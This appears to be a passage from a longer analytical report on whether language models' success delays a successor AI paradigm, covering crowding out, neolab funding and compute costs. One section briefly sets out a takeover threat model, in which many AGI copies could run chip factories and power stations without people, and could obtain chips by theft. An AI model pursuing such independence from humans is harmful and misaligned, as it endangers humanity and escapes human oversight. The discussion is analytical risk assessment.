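*Superintelligence 27* warned that the chapter's many detailed lines of reasoning might be brittle, and this illustration certainly is. If emulations could cut the later risk from AI to 10%, the total risk without neuromorphic AI would fall to 19%, and the plan would be worthwhile up to a *q* of about 35%. If they cut it only to 25%, the total would be 32.5%, and the plan would not be worthwhile even if neuromorphic AI were impossible. Nobody can estimate how much emulations would help with anything like this precision.

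### Eth's proposal for neural probes

Eth agrees that speeding up emulation is a good idea only if it does not make neuromorphic AI more likely to come first. He therefore looks for a technology that emulation needs but neuromorphic AI could do without. He suggests the nanoscale neural probe, a device yet to be developed that would record activity inside a living brain at a finer scale than a single cell.

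Eth argues that emulation will need such probes because much of the brain's information processing happens inside neurons and at the synapses, the junctions between them. Neurons use around ten common chemical messengers and some 200 less common ones, and can influence one another without a direct connection. Slices of a dead brain show its structure but not its activity. MRI scans are too coarse, and methods that record single cells cannot follow large circuits. Neuromorphic AI could be built without this detail if researchers found the brain's general principles by other means, and its designers could fill any gaps with their own algorithms.

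Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2008 that automated microscopes and laboratory experiments on neurons might be enough for emulation. Eth is very doubtful. The physicist Richard Jones has a stronger objection, noted in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014). He thinks an emulation would have to simulate the brain's molecules, which he considers infeasible. If he is right, the project could still advance neuroscience, and so neuromorphic AI, without producing an emulation.

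Probes would also help neuroscience in general, so they could bring neuromorphic AI forward relative to AI from scratch. Eth replies that neuromorphic AI and emulation have similar requirements and are likely to arrive close together, while AI from scratch is more likely to arrive at a quite different time. A modest push could then put emulation ahead of neuromorphic AI without changing whether neuromorphic AI comes before AI from scratch. Suppose, using invented dates, that neuromorphic AI is due in year 30, emulation in year 32 and AI from scratch in year 50. If probes bring neuromorphic AI forward by two years and emulation by five, emulation arrives in year 27, one year before neuromorphic AI.

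The reply fails if emulation, neuromorphic AI and AI from scratch are all close in time. If AI from scratch is due in year 29 and probes bring emulation forward by only three years, neuromorphic AI arrives first, in year 28. Without the probes, AI from scratch would have come first. Eth's plan is therefore most likely to backfire when emulation and AI are close in time, which is the condition Bostrom sets.

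### What each technology needs

The disagreement between Bostrom and Eth depends on whether neuromorphic AI needs only part of what emulation needs. Both technologies require fast computers and much neuroscience, and according to Eth, emulation also requires probes. If neuromorphic AI required only what the two share, people could build it as soon as those parts were ready, and emulation could not become possible any earlier. Better probes would make emulation possible sooner, but not before neuromorphic AI.

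Eth's plan can work because neuromorphic AI and emulation may require different kinds of knowledge. He says neuromorphic AI needs a greater conceptual understanding of the brain, while emulation needs more knowledge of the details. If conceptual understanding is hard to get, emulation could come first. If it emerges from studying the details, as Bostrom thought likely, the two technologies are strongly coupled, and probes might strengthen that coupling by showing researchers how living circuits work.

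The same test applies to language models. If Byrnes is right that the main thing missing for a brain-like successor is a learning algorithm, the two are strongly coupled only if work on language models helps someone find that algorithm.

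## Whether success draws people and money away from rival approaches

The most common reason for expecting language models to delay a successor is that they take up people and money the successor needs. This is *crowding out*, and the argument has four premises:

- people, chips, money and attention for AI research are scarce, at least over a period of years;
- when one approach succeeds, the rewards for working on it rise, and these resources move towards it;
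- the successor needs the resources that move;
- without the success, they would have gone to the successor.

People and money have clearly moved towards language models. The argument that this shift holds back a successor is weaker, because much of what moved may be of little use to the successor, or would otherwise have gone somewhere else.

### Chollet's estimate of five to ten years

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designed a well-known reasoning test, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "quite a few years, probably like 5-10 years". In his account, OpenAI had caused leading companies to stop publishing their best research and had set off the excitement about language models, which absorbed resources that could have gone to "everything else". He regarded language models as a diversion from the path to AGI.

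His estimate was partly a forecast, because it was longer than the four years between GPT-3's release in 2020 and the interview. Even if everyone working on rival approaches had stopped in 2020 and picked up where they left off in June 2024, the loss would have been four years. A longer setback requires the diversion to continue, or the end of open publication to do lasting damage.

Chollet also said that about a thousand times fewer people worked on AI in 2015 or 2016 than now, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions. If that is right, the variety of research matters more than the number of researchers. But such growth also makes it less plausible that rival approaches are short of people, because even if only 0.1% of today's researchers work on them, that is as many people as the whole field had then.

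In François Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. Chollet designed it so that memorised answers would not help. According to Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet*, the best AI systems solved 34% of the tasks in June 2024, while most people can solve 84%. That month, Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a prize of more than $1 million to redirect research towards new designs. Chollet favoured searching through possible short programs, using deep learning to guide the search.

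Knoop expected the test to last for years. Six months later, OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason before answering, scored 75.7% within the public leaderboard's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public examples, but Chollet still called the result a surprising and important jump (quoted in Willison, 2024).

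ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* quoted Chollet as saying that even top models scored below 1%, and that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% on a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. On the second setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are far simpler and more predictable than the real world.

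Chollet now says progress has been twice as fast as he predicted and expects AGI sooner than before, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* still repeated his 2024 remark in October 2026 and added that no language model had come close on the test, a claim that ARC Prize's own figures contradict.

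By Chollet's measure, language models look much less like an off-ramp from the path to AGI than they did in 2024, which weakens the claim that they have delayed AGI. They could still have delayed a rival paradigm, because a language model that reaches AGI quickly might leave rivals with even fewer researchers.

Some of the rival work has continued inside the current paradigm. Astra wrote its notes on the games in its own compact symbolic code, and when testers gave it a computer to program, it built search algorithms for particular games. That resembles the mixture of deep learning and program search Chollet had hoped for. A small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python also won first place in a milestone contest that ARC Prize (2026) had set up to encourage new ideas. Moving to language models therefore did not always take researchers away from the ideas they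 had worked on before.

### Other researchers who describe crowding out

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, used nearly the same image as Chollet on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He said that scaling, the practice of training ever larger models on more data, had "sucked out all the air in the room" and that everyone had started to do the same thing, which left the world with more companies than ideas. But he thinks this is ending. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* reports his rough estimate that research dominated from 2012 to 2020, scaling dominated from 2020 to 2025, and research would return from 2026.

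Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to pursue a different kind of AI at his own company, AMI Labs. Fortune (2025) reported that he told a conference Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotized" by generative AI and that new research had to happen elsewhere. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him describing the industry's shared approach as "a trench that everybody is digging". In 2026 he said that companies poach the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none can risk taking a different approach, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

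LeCun and Sutskever know the industry well, but both run companies whose appeal to investors depends on the industry having missed something. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has the opposite interest and disagrees with them. In January 2026 he said that the field had never left the age of research and that transformers were not a dead end, according to Stellar Moments' interview summary, *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026).

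Hassabis accepts that commercial success hinders research in some ways. He told the Semafor journalist Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that memory chips were in short supply and that companies now had to "balance serving with training", meaning that chips used to answer customers' questions are unavailable for building new models. He also regretted that commercial pressure kept research secret. Albergotti concluded that the success of generative AI might delay whatever comes after it, but Hassabis said only that slower progress might be a good thing.

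The effect of secrecy is uncertain even within the companies. Staff at leading labs usually tell Albergotti that it makes little difference, because people change employers so often that the research might as well be public. Secrecy also affects some research more than others. University researchers looking for a new paradigm still publish openly and can read each other's work. They lose access to the large companies' discoveries, but this matters only if those discoveries would help them.

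### Why companies and researchers follow the leader

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why a successful company may have little reason to look for something better. A new product would replace income the company already has, which is now called the *replacement effect*. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from language models, and a successor technology would earn $15 billion a year but make language models worthless. The company would gain only $5 billion a year from inventing it, while a newcomer would gain all $15 billion. If the research cost the equivalent of $8 billion a year, only the newcomer would pay for it.

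The replacement effect disappears if the company expects a rival to invent the successor anyway. Its choice is then between $15 billion and nothing, so it has as much reason to invest as the newcomer. The effect also matters little when the successor would be hugely profitable. If the successor would earn $1,000 billion a year, giving up $10 billion is a minor cost. Language-model companies face several strong competitors and say they are pursuing AGI, so the replacement effect probably does little to deter them. LeCun's explanation fits them better, since a company that spends a year on a risky alternative may lose customers to rivals that did not.

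Individual researchers face a related problem. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models what happens when a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Suppose half of all new AI researchers prefer language models and half prefer a rival approach. Each newcomer values their preferred approach at 10 and the other at 6. Every researcher already working on an approach adds 0.1 to its value, through shared tools, jobs and colleagues who understand the work.

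While the two groups are about the same size, each newcomer chooses the approach they prefer. But newcomers arrive in random order, so one group eventually gets ahead by chance. Once language models lead by more than 40 researchers, the advantage of numbers exceeds the 4-point difference in taste, and every later newcomer chooses language models, even those who prefer the rival. With these numbers, one approach wins permanently after about 1,700 arrivals on average. The winner may not be the approach that would have served everyone best in the long run, because each newcomer considers only the benefits available at the time.

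This is *lock-in*, and it describes much of what Sutskever and LeCun complain about, but it is not inevitable. If an approach's popularity can add at most 3 points to its appeal, people who prefer the rival by 4 points never switch, and half the newcomers keep choosing the rival. Real researchers also vary in how strongly they feel. LeCun left Meta after twelve years rather than work on language models, and people with convictions that strong are the most likely to be pursuing a successor already.

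Computer chips can have a similar effect. Sara Hooker, in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, whether or not they are the best. Her main example is deep learning, whose basic methods existed for decades before suitable chips did. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, by Hooker's account, other researchers did the same with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games.

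Companies now design chips around the operations that language models use most. A successor that relied on different operations would look slow next to them. Suppose new chips run language models 100 times faster than old ones but a rival algorithm only twice as fast. The rival has fallen behind by a factor of 50, but its researchers can still do twice as much computation as before. The hardware lottery is therefore more likely to draw attention away from a rival than to make research on it impossible. If brain-like AGI needs as little hardware as Byrnes expects, its researchers can probably manage with the chips they have.

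### Byrnes's trade-off between scaling and algorithms

Byrnes suggested another form of crowding out in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023). He guessed that scaling and algorithmic progress "are currently trading off against each other", since time and money spent on larger training runs cannot also go into better learning methods. If so, restricting scale would speed up work on algorithms.

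He concluded that pausing the training of giant models was probably good if scaled-up language models could transform the world by themselves, but probably counterproductive if doing so required a very different kind of AI. In the second case, he thought, the main thing missing was better algorithms, and GPT-4's scale or much less would be enough to run them. In June 2026 he wrote that he basically stood by the essay, apart from its use of the word "plateau".

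The trade-off is plausible within a company, where managers divide a fixed staff between projects. It's less clear how much of the freed effort would go to a successor. Suppose a company has 800 people scaling up models and 200 working on algorithms, ten of whom are looking for a new paradigm. A limit on scale moves 400 people to algorithms. If they divide their time as the original 200 did, the search for a new paradigm triples to thirty people, but the other 380 who moved still work on better language models.

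A company barred from running its largest training job has spare chips that could speed up experiments with new algorithms, which would strengthen the trade-off. But a limit on scale may also reduce revenue and investment, leaving less money for research of every kind. Byrnes said he had "various reasons" for his guess but did not list them, and he offered no measurements.

He also worries about campaigns against language models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he points out that researchers trying to replace language models can tell campaigners that they dislike these models too. Almost everyone he can think of who does the most dangerous research already describes it in terms that suggest safety, such as "controllability" or "robustness", and he thinks most of them are sincere but mistaken. Opposition to language models could then bring support, and perhaps funding, to the search for a successor, partly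 reversing any crowding out.

### Whether AI research has become narrower

Before ChatGPT existed, Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos looked for signs that some AI methods were crowding out others. For *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), they used the text of AI papers on arXiv, a public site for research papers, to measure how varied the papers' topics were each year. Variety had stopped growing in the years before the study. Papers with authors from private companies covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic ones and had more influence on later work. Company researchers also concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power, at the expense of other methods.

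This supports the idea that successful companies pull research in their direction, but it is weaker evidence of delay than it first appears. Measures of variety depend on each topic's share of papers, not on the total number of papers. A rival approach that keeps the same small share of a fast-growing field receives more work every year, even though variety has not increased. The amount of work affects when the successor arrives more than the share does, unless the extra papers mostly repeat each other.

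Movva and colleagues examined the language-model boom itself in *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (2024), using 16,979 papers from the same site. About half the first authors in 2023 had come from parts of computer science outside language processing, direct evidence that researchers moved. Industry's share of the papers fell that year, largely because Google and other big companies published less, which fits Chollet's complaint about secrecy.

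But the study began with papers about language models, so it could not show what the newcomers had given up. Someone who studied computer vision and wrote one paper on chatbots may have kept working on vision. Even those who did leave their old subjects had mostly not been looking for a new route to AGI, because few computer scientists in any field are.

Chollet and Knoop describe a subtler loss, which is attention. Chollet said researchers take up a benchmark once a group makes a first breakthrough on it, and then write papers trying to beat that group. Almost nobody worked on his test while existing methods failed at it. He said the big companies tried it, got bad results and published nothing.

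Johan Chu and James Evans found broader evidence for this pattern in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), which analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field publishes more papers each year, citations concentrate on work that is already famous, and new papers find it harder to become widely known. Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too much to read fall back on work they all recognise. AI has grown faster than most fields, so a good paper on an unfamiliar learning algorithm may now be less likely to get noticed, even though it may be easier to publish.

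Figures on money are cruder. Generative AI received nearly half of all AI funding in 2023, according to Freethink. More than half therefore went to other kinds of AI, though most of that presumably paid for products rather than basic research. The figure also doesn't show what investors would have funded without generative AI. Many might have put their money into something other than AI.

### If the successor needs only a few people

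Crowding out matters much less if a handful of people will find the successor with small experiments, as Byrnes expects. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that progress towards AGI depends mainly on researchers who play with toy models and share their results on public websites. These researchers don't need a data centre, and they have already chosen an unfashionable subject.

Suppose 200 people in the world are doing the relevant research and would find the successor in ten years. If language-model companies hire 20 of them, the remaining 180 need about eleven years. The delay is still only about a year if the boom also draws away half of all other computer scientists, since they weren't working on the successor. To delay the successor by ten years, the companies would have to hire 100 of the 200.

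Sutskever's examples of past breakthroughs support the premise that small experiments can be enough. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the deep learning boom in 2012, used two graphics chips. None of the experiments behind the transformer, introduced in 2017, used more than 64 chips, which he compares to about two of today's. In the 1990s, people with good ideas could not get computers powerful enough to convince anyone that the ideas worked. By this account, a shortage of chips should no longer prevent someone from showing that a new idea works.

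The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that the transformer became famous only after people tested it at larger and larger scales. A company with 50 promising ideas may need a lot of computing power to tell which one is the next transformer. Sutskever answered that his company's $3 billion goes further than it seems, because larger competitors spend much of their money on serving customers and developing products. But few people with a new idea have $3 billion. If testing at scale is necessary, the success of language models could delay a rival approach mainly after the first discovery, when its inventors need chips and investors.

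Byrnes expects a new paradigm to struggle to attract attention or earn money until it can do things that language models cannot, and language models can already do a lot. In the 2010s, a program that held a passable conversation would have made its inventors famous, but a brain-like system that did so today would look like a poor chatbot. Each improvement in language models makes such a system harder to fund. But if Byrnes is right about how little work remains at that stage, its inventors may not need much funding.

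The boom may also affect people who have not yet chosen a subject. The 200 researchers in the example will retire or lose interest, and their replacements will come from students whose teachers, textbooks and job prospects increasingly concern language models. A survey of current researchers would not show this loss. But the boom has also brought far more students into AI, and a few of them will become bored with language models. We don't know whether the supply of unconventional researchers has risen or fallen, and this is probably the most important unknown in the argument.

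More people might not have found the successor any sooner. Byrnes notes that simple and valuable inventions, such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin, sometimes go unmade for years. A $1 million prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has long gone unclaimed. If finding the successor is like that, most of the people whom language models drew away would have failed, and losing them caused little delay.

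### Safer alternatives

Crowding out affects safe approaches as well as dangerous ones. A student who takes a job at a chatbot company might otherwise have worked on brain-like AGI, or just as easily on a design that people could understand and control more easily than a language model. If every alternative loses half its researchers, a dangerous successor and a safe one both arrive later, and whichever was ahead is still ahead.

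The success of language models may hold back a safer design more than a dangerous one. The dangerous successor Byrnes describes depends on only a few people and a few chips, so it has little to lose when people and money go elsewhere. A safer design might need large teams to check its behaviour, build tools and make it competitive, and those teams are expensive when language-model companies are bidding for the same engineers.

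Research on how to make a brain-like AGI safe also competes for people. In 2023, Byrnes wrote in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* that many of his colleagues claimed to think other kinds of AI were quite likely, yet spoke and acted as if all the danger would come from systems like language models. His colleagues may be right about where the danger lies. If they are wrong, the success of language models has drawn people away from preparing for the successor, perhaps more people than it has drawn away from building it.

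## Whether the money and chips reach the successor

The success of language models may also pay for their replacement. Investors who see how much AI can earn may fund companies that reject language models. The leading labs can spend some of their revenue on research with no immediate use. Chips and data centres built for language models could later train or run a different kind of AI.

### Companies founded to go beyond language models

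Journalists use the word *neolab* for a new AI company that puts research ahead of products. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 neolabs founded over two years, which raised a combined $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. Some are not looking for a new paradigm. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, raised $2 billion and offers a tool for adapting existing AI models. But three of the best-funded neolabs say they are doing something different from the big labs.

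Fortune reported in December 2025 that LeCun's AMI Labs hoped to raise €500 million (about $586 million). By March 2026, when it was less than three months old, the company had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The investors included Jeff Bezos's investment office and the chip makers Nvidia and Samsung. According to the Singapore Economic Development Board, they also included Temasek, a Singaporean investment company, and Sea, the owner of the online shop Shopee.

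AMI Labs argues that predicting what comes next works very well for language but badly for data from cameras and other sensors, because much of that data is unpredictable. Its models are meant to learn a simplified description of a scene and predict how that description will change. For example, a model watching a tree in the wind could predict that the trunk will stay still and ignore the path of each leaf. If the model can also predict the results of its own actions, it can compare several plans and choose one.

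Ineffable Intelligence departs further from language models. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, founded the company in London in late 2025. He plans to build a "superlearner", an agent that gets all its knowledge by acting in an environment and observing the results, with no pretraining and no human data. The company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from Cooley, the law firm that advised it.

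Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Sutskever's company, has raised the most money while disclosing the least about its work. In early 2025 it had about 20 employees and no product, yet investors valued it at $30 billion, six times its value in September 2024. Sutskever told associates he had found a "different mountain to climb", according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* quotes him as saying that the work concerns overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions.

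In July 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI after a rare look at its research, and that SSI would increase its computing power tenfold. Neither company disclosed the amount. The Economist put it at $5 billion, which would bring SSI's total funding to $8 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total at $7 billion, and also reports speculation that SSI has built a language model that updates its weights as it reads. If the speculation is right, much of the money that seemed to be going to alternatives to the current paradigm went to an extension of it.

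### Why investors paid

Ineffable's investors have explained their reasons in most detail. Huang and Lin give these reasons in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written for Sequoia Capital, which co-led the funding round. Their main evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's Go program that learned without human games. They say removing the human data raised the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. At a gap of 1,300 points, the weaker player should win only about one game in 1,800.

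Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* calls the investment "the ultimate people bet" and says Ineffable's thesis is that human knowledge limits how intelligent today's AI can become. In *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues point out that evolution had no existing intelligence to imitate.

Go, however, is a favourable case because it has exact rules and a clear winner. A program can play itself millions of times, and every game shows which side did better. There is no such score for starting a company or founding a science. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* gives early 2028 as the median forecast for Ineffable Intelligence's first public result, and games or simulated environments as its likely source.

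These investors were partly paying for reputations that predate the chatbot boom. Silver, for example, made his name with AlphaGo. Investors also backed DeepMind and OpenAI before either had much to sell. Some money would therefore have gone to alternatives even if language models had failed. But it is hard to imagine a company less than three months old raising a billion dollars without the boom. Part of the money can be traced directly to the boom, because Nvidia sells chips to language-model companies and their suppliers and has invested in both AMI and SSI. According to Globes, SSI will probably return Nvidia's investment by buying its processors.

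This source of money depends on AI remaining profitable or at least fashionable, so an investment bust could cut it off.

### The sums beside spending on language models

The neolabs' $23 billion over two years is about 2% of the actual and planned capital spending of just four companies in the same period. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). The first funding rounds of AMI and Ineffable total $2.13 billion, roughly what the four companies planned to spend every 26 hours in 2026. The comparison is loose, because the four companies' figure covers buildings and equipment for all their business, including ordinary cloud computing, while the neolabs' money also has to cover salaries.

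A small share can still pay for a lot of research. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, including equipment, AMI's $1.03 billion would employ 200 people for five years. If only 200 people were already doing the relevant research, as in the earlier example, that would double the number, provided AMI could find another 200 with suitable ideas. If it hired the existing 200 instead, they would have better equipment and higher salaries, but the number of researchers would not grow. A company can also raise a lot of money without employing many people. Globes reports that SSI has a little over 50 employees, which works out at almost $140 million raised for each.

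AMI's money may also help researchers elsewhere, since the company says it will publish its work and release software openly. SSI's money probably will not help them, because SSI keeps its research secret.

### Whether these companies claim to be safer

AMI says its systems will be "controllable and safe", planning actions within what it calls safety guardrails. It intends them for uses where reliability matters, such as healthcare and industrial control. SSI describes a safe superintelligence as its only goal and product, and the joint announcement with Nvidia describes its target as "robustly aligned". Huang and Lin make no safety claim for Ineffable. Index Ventures quotes Silver as saying that the company should represent "the best of humanity, for humanity", but this statement of purpose doesn't explain how the superlearner would come to share it.

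None of these statements compares the proposed system with a language model of equal capability, so they do not show that it would be relatively safe. AMI's claim has some logic, because a system that predicts the results of a plan before acting can be built to reject bad plans. But that works only if the predictions are right and the guardrails describe what people want. Byrnes's brain-like AGI would also learn a model of the world and use it to compare plans, and he thinks it would be very dangerous by default.

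SSI's rumoured method, continual learning, raises a similar problem. Globes cites experts who think a model that keeps learning should be safer, but it notes that earlier attempts to train models while they were in use sometimes weakened their safety restraints. Byrnes considers continual learning one of the dangers of brain-like AGI.

Ineffable's approach comes closest to what Byrnes fears, a system that learns from scratch without the imitation he credits for language models' relative safety. Huang and Lin present the lack of imitation as the attraction, asking what it would mean to build a mind "that is not a copy of our own" and praising AlphaGo Zero's somewhat non-human style of play. If Byrnes is right about both the danger and the method, the language model boom has helped direct more than a billion dollars to the kind of research he most wants to fail.

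### Exploratory research inside the leading labs

Much less is publicly known about what the leading labs spend on looking for a new paradigm. Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that the labs will not risk pursuing one while larger language models keep getting better. He also thinks they already have proposals "lying around". If scaling stopped working, he expects they would spend a few confused months trying these out before progress resumed.

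He offers no evidence about the proposals, but they would not have to cost much. Reserving 1% of the four companies' planned 2026 spending for exploratory work would provide $7.25 billion, more than three times what AMI and Ineffable raised in their first rounds combined. A lab could also think of a promising method and leave it undeveloped for years. In that case, the lab's revenue would have sped up the method's discovery, but its success with language models would have delayed the method's development.

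The careers of LeCun, Silver and Sutskever suggest that big companies are better places to become a leading researcher than to pursue an unfashionable idea. They worked for years at Meta, DeepMind and OpenAI respectively, and each then left to start his own company, perhaps for more freedom or a larger share of the profits. The labs had helped pay for the experience that later attracted investors.

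A large company can also buy a share in a rival approach. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has invested in SSI, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026). This partly avoids the replacement effect that Arrow described. If SSI makes language models worthless, Alphabet loses some of its income but owns part of the replacement.

### Scaling up a second time

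Alexander argues that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, which nobody would have to do again. He thinks that if someone invented a new paradigm in 2030, any leading lab willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. Byrnes similarly argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that getting from the first language models in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023 required huge data centres and a large pool of experts in machine learning and in running programs across many chips. He does not expect the next paradigm to face those bottlenecks.

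Much of Alexander's argument depends on the phrase "willing to bet on it". In the years after 2017, researchers were also learning that larger transformers would be worth the money, and the inventors of a new method would have to show the same for theirs. Devoting chips to an unproven method also means giving up income from customers.

SSI is a partial test of how long money and chips take to reach a successor. After two years of work, it announced in a post that its research was "worth scaling" and that Nvidia was investing (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Nvidia had seen the research before it agreed to the partnership, and SSI's compute is due to increase tenfold within twelve months. This speed fits Alexander's argument that computing power follows quickly once a backer believes in a method. The case also suggests that the boom's money matters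 most after the first discovery. But nobody outside the company can tell whether SSI has found a new paradigm, and a tenfold increase from a small base may still leave it far behind the leading labs.

### The price of a lifetime's computation

In 2025, a commenter on Byrnes's essay made a different argument about chips, replying to someone who saw no reason to expect a better paradigm within ten years if language models fell short. The commenter estimated that a human brain performs very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, or 3 × 10¹⁴ a second over thirty years, though estimates of the brain's speed differ by several factors of ten. That much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the commenter expected the price to fall to about $30,000 in five years. The commenter argued that if AGI becomes achievable around the time researchers can afford many experiments on this scale, that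 time has arrived, but did not think such reasons alone justified more than about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years.

The same prices apply to other estimates of what a successor would need. Byrnes's figure for brain-like AGI is lower, while Greenblatt, replying to Byrnes, imagines an early version that needs 1,000 times a human lifetime's computation to match top experts.

| Size of one training run | Cost in 2025 | Cost in 2030 |
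|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's estimate, 2 × 10²² operations | $13,000 | $2,000 |
| One human lifetime, 3 × 10²³ operations | $200,000 | $30,000 |
| A thousand lifetimes, 3 × 10²⁶ operations | $200 million | $30 million |

A university group could already afford a run of the size Byrnes expects, but discovery would also take many failed runs. A thousand attempts at that size would have cost $13 million in 2025, which AMI or Ineffable could easily afford but most university groups could not. At a thousand lifetimes per run, AMI's first funding round would have paid for about five attempts. The neolabs' money therefore makes the most difference if the successor is harder to train than Byrnes thinks but a billion dollars is still enough.

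It isn't clear how much language models have contributed to the fall in chip prices, since chips were getting cheaper for decades before them. The boom funds faster chip design, but it also brings in rich customers who compete for the same supply. The commenter's figures imply that the price halves about every 1.8 years. At that rate, if competition from language-model companies doubled the price, a researcher with a fixed budget would have to wait about 1.8 years longer to afford the same experiment, and if the boom halved the price, the wait would be about 1.8 years shorter.

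### If the successor needs very few chips

If Byrnes is right about computing needs, big data centres do little to speed up discovery, and removing them all would hardly slow a project that uses ten chips. He expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train a superintelligence once the method is known, and he doesn't expect its developers to need new investment to buy or rent chips.

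Byrnes expects there to be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of AGIs at human speed by the time the successor arrives. This could weaken a familiar argument for optimism, that an AI would not wipe out humanity because nobody would be left to run the power stations and chip factories. With hundreds of millions of copies, an AI might be able to do that work itself. Byrnes thinks AGIs could recover even if they started with far fewer chips, so his case does not depend on the number, but a large number makes it more plausible that they could manage without people. This many chips would be an overhang, which some people give as a reason to prefer early progress in AI.

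Most of the chips would already be running language models for paying customers, so running a successor on them would require renting them, stealing them or persuading their owners to switch. Heavy demand makes renting more expensive, which helps delay the successor a little. But if one chip can run a worker as capable as a person, it could probably earn far more that way than from chatbots, and the successor's owners could outbid almost anyone.

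On Greenblatt's view, data centres have a much larger effect on when the danger arrives. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of a thousand lifetimes would then take about 24 years on 1,000 chips but less than three months on 100,000. He expects developers to scale up a new method fairly quickly if the data centres built for language models are still there, and much more slowly if they must wait for factories to make more chips. If he is right, the boom could bring the danger forward by years, even if it did nothing to hasten the original idea. If running such a system also took a thousand times more chips, the world's supply would support hundreds of thousands of copies instead of hundreds of millions, which would make the system less dangerous at first.

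### Whether the chips would suit it

All of this assumes that a successor can use chips designed for language models. SSI's choice of hardware gives some support for that. Exame reports that SSI had been using Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and is now adding Nvidia's Vera Rubin system. Dina reports that OpenAI is also deploying Vera Rubin. SSI claims a different method, yet it has found two kinds of mainstream AI hardware good enough. This evidence is weak, though, because SSI's method may turn out to be a kind of language model.

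An agent that learns by acting may benefit less from these chips, because it needs an environment to act in, and the software that simulates one may run better on ordinary processors. If a training run spends half its time on learning and half on simulation, chips that make the learning ten times faster would make the whole run only 1.8 times faster. A brain-like algorithm might also involve many small, irregular steps that leave most of a chip idle.

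A poor match with existing chips would matter less for a method that needs only ten of them, since its inventors could make up for a tenfold loss of speed by using a hundred. They might also get better hardware once a chip maker took an interest. Nvidia and SSI plan to work together on Nvidia's current and future systems, drawing on what SSI has learned. But designing and manufacturing new chips takes years, so if a successor ran badly on existing ones, people would have more time between its discovery and its widespread use.

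## Whether AI systems will do the research that finds the successor

Language models might also help find the successor by doing some of the research. For this to bring the successor forward, they must speed up AI research, the speed-up must extend to finding new learning methods as well as improving the present one, and somebody must direct them to that task. The evidence that language models speed up AI research became much stronger during 2026, but nearly all of it comes from companies using them to build better language models. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether they are also useful for finding new learning methods.

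### How much language models speed up AI research

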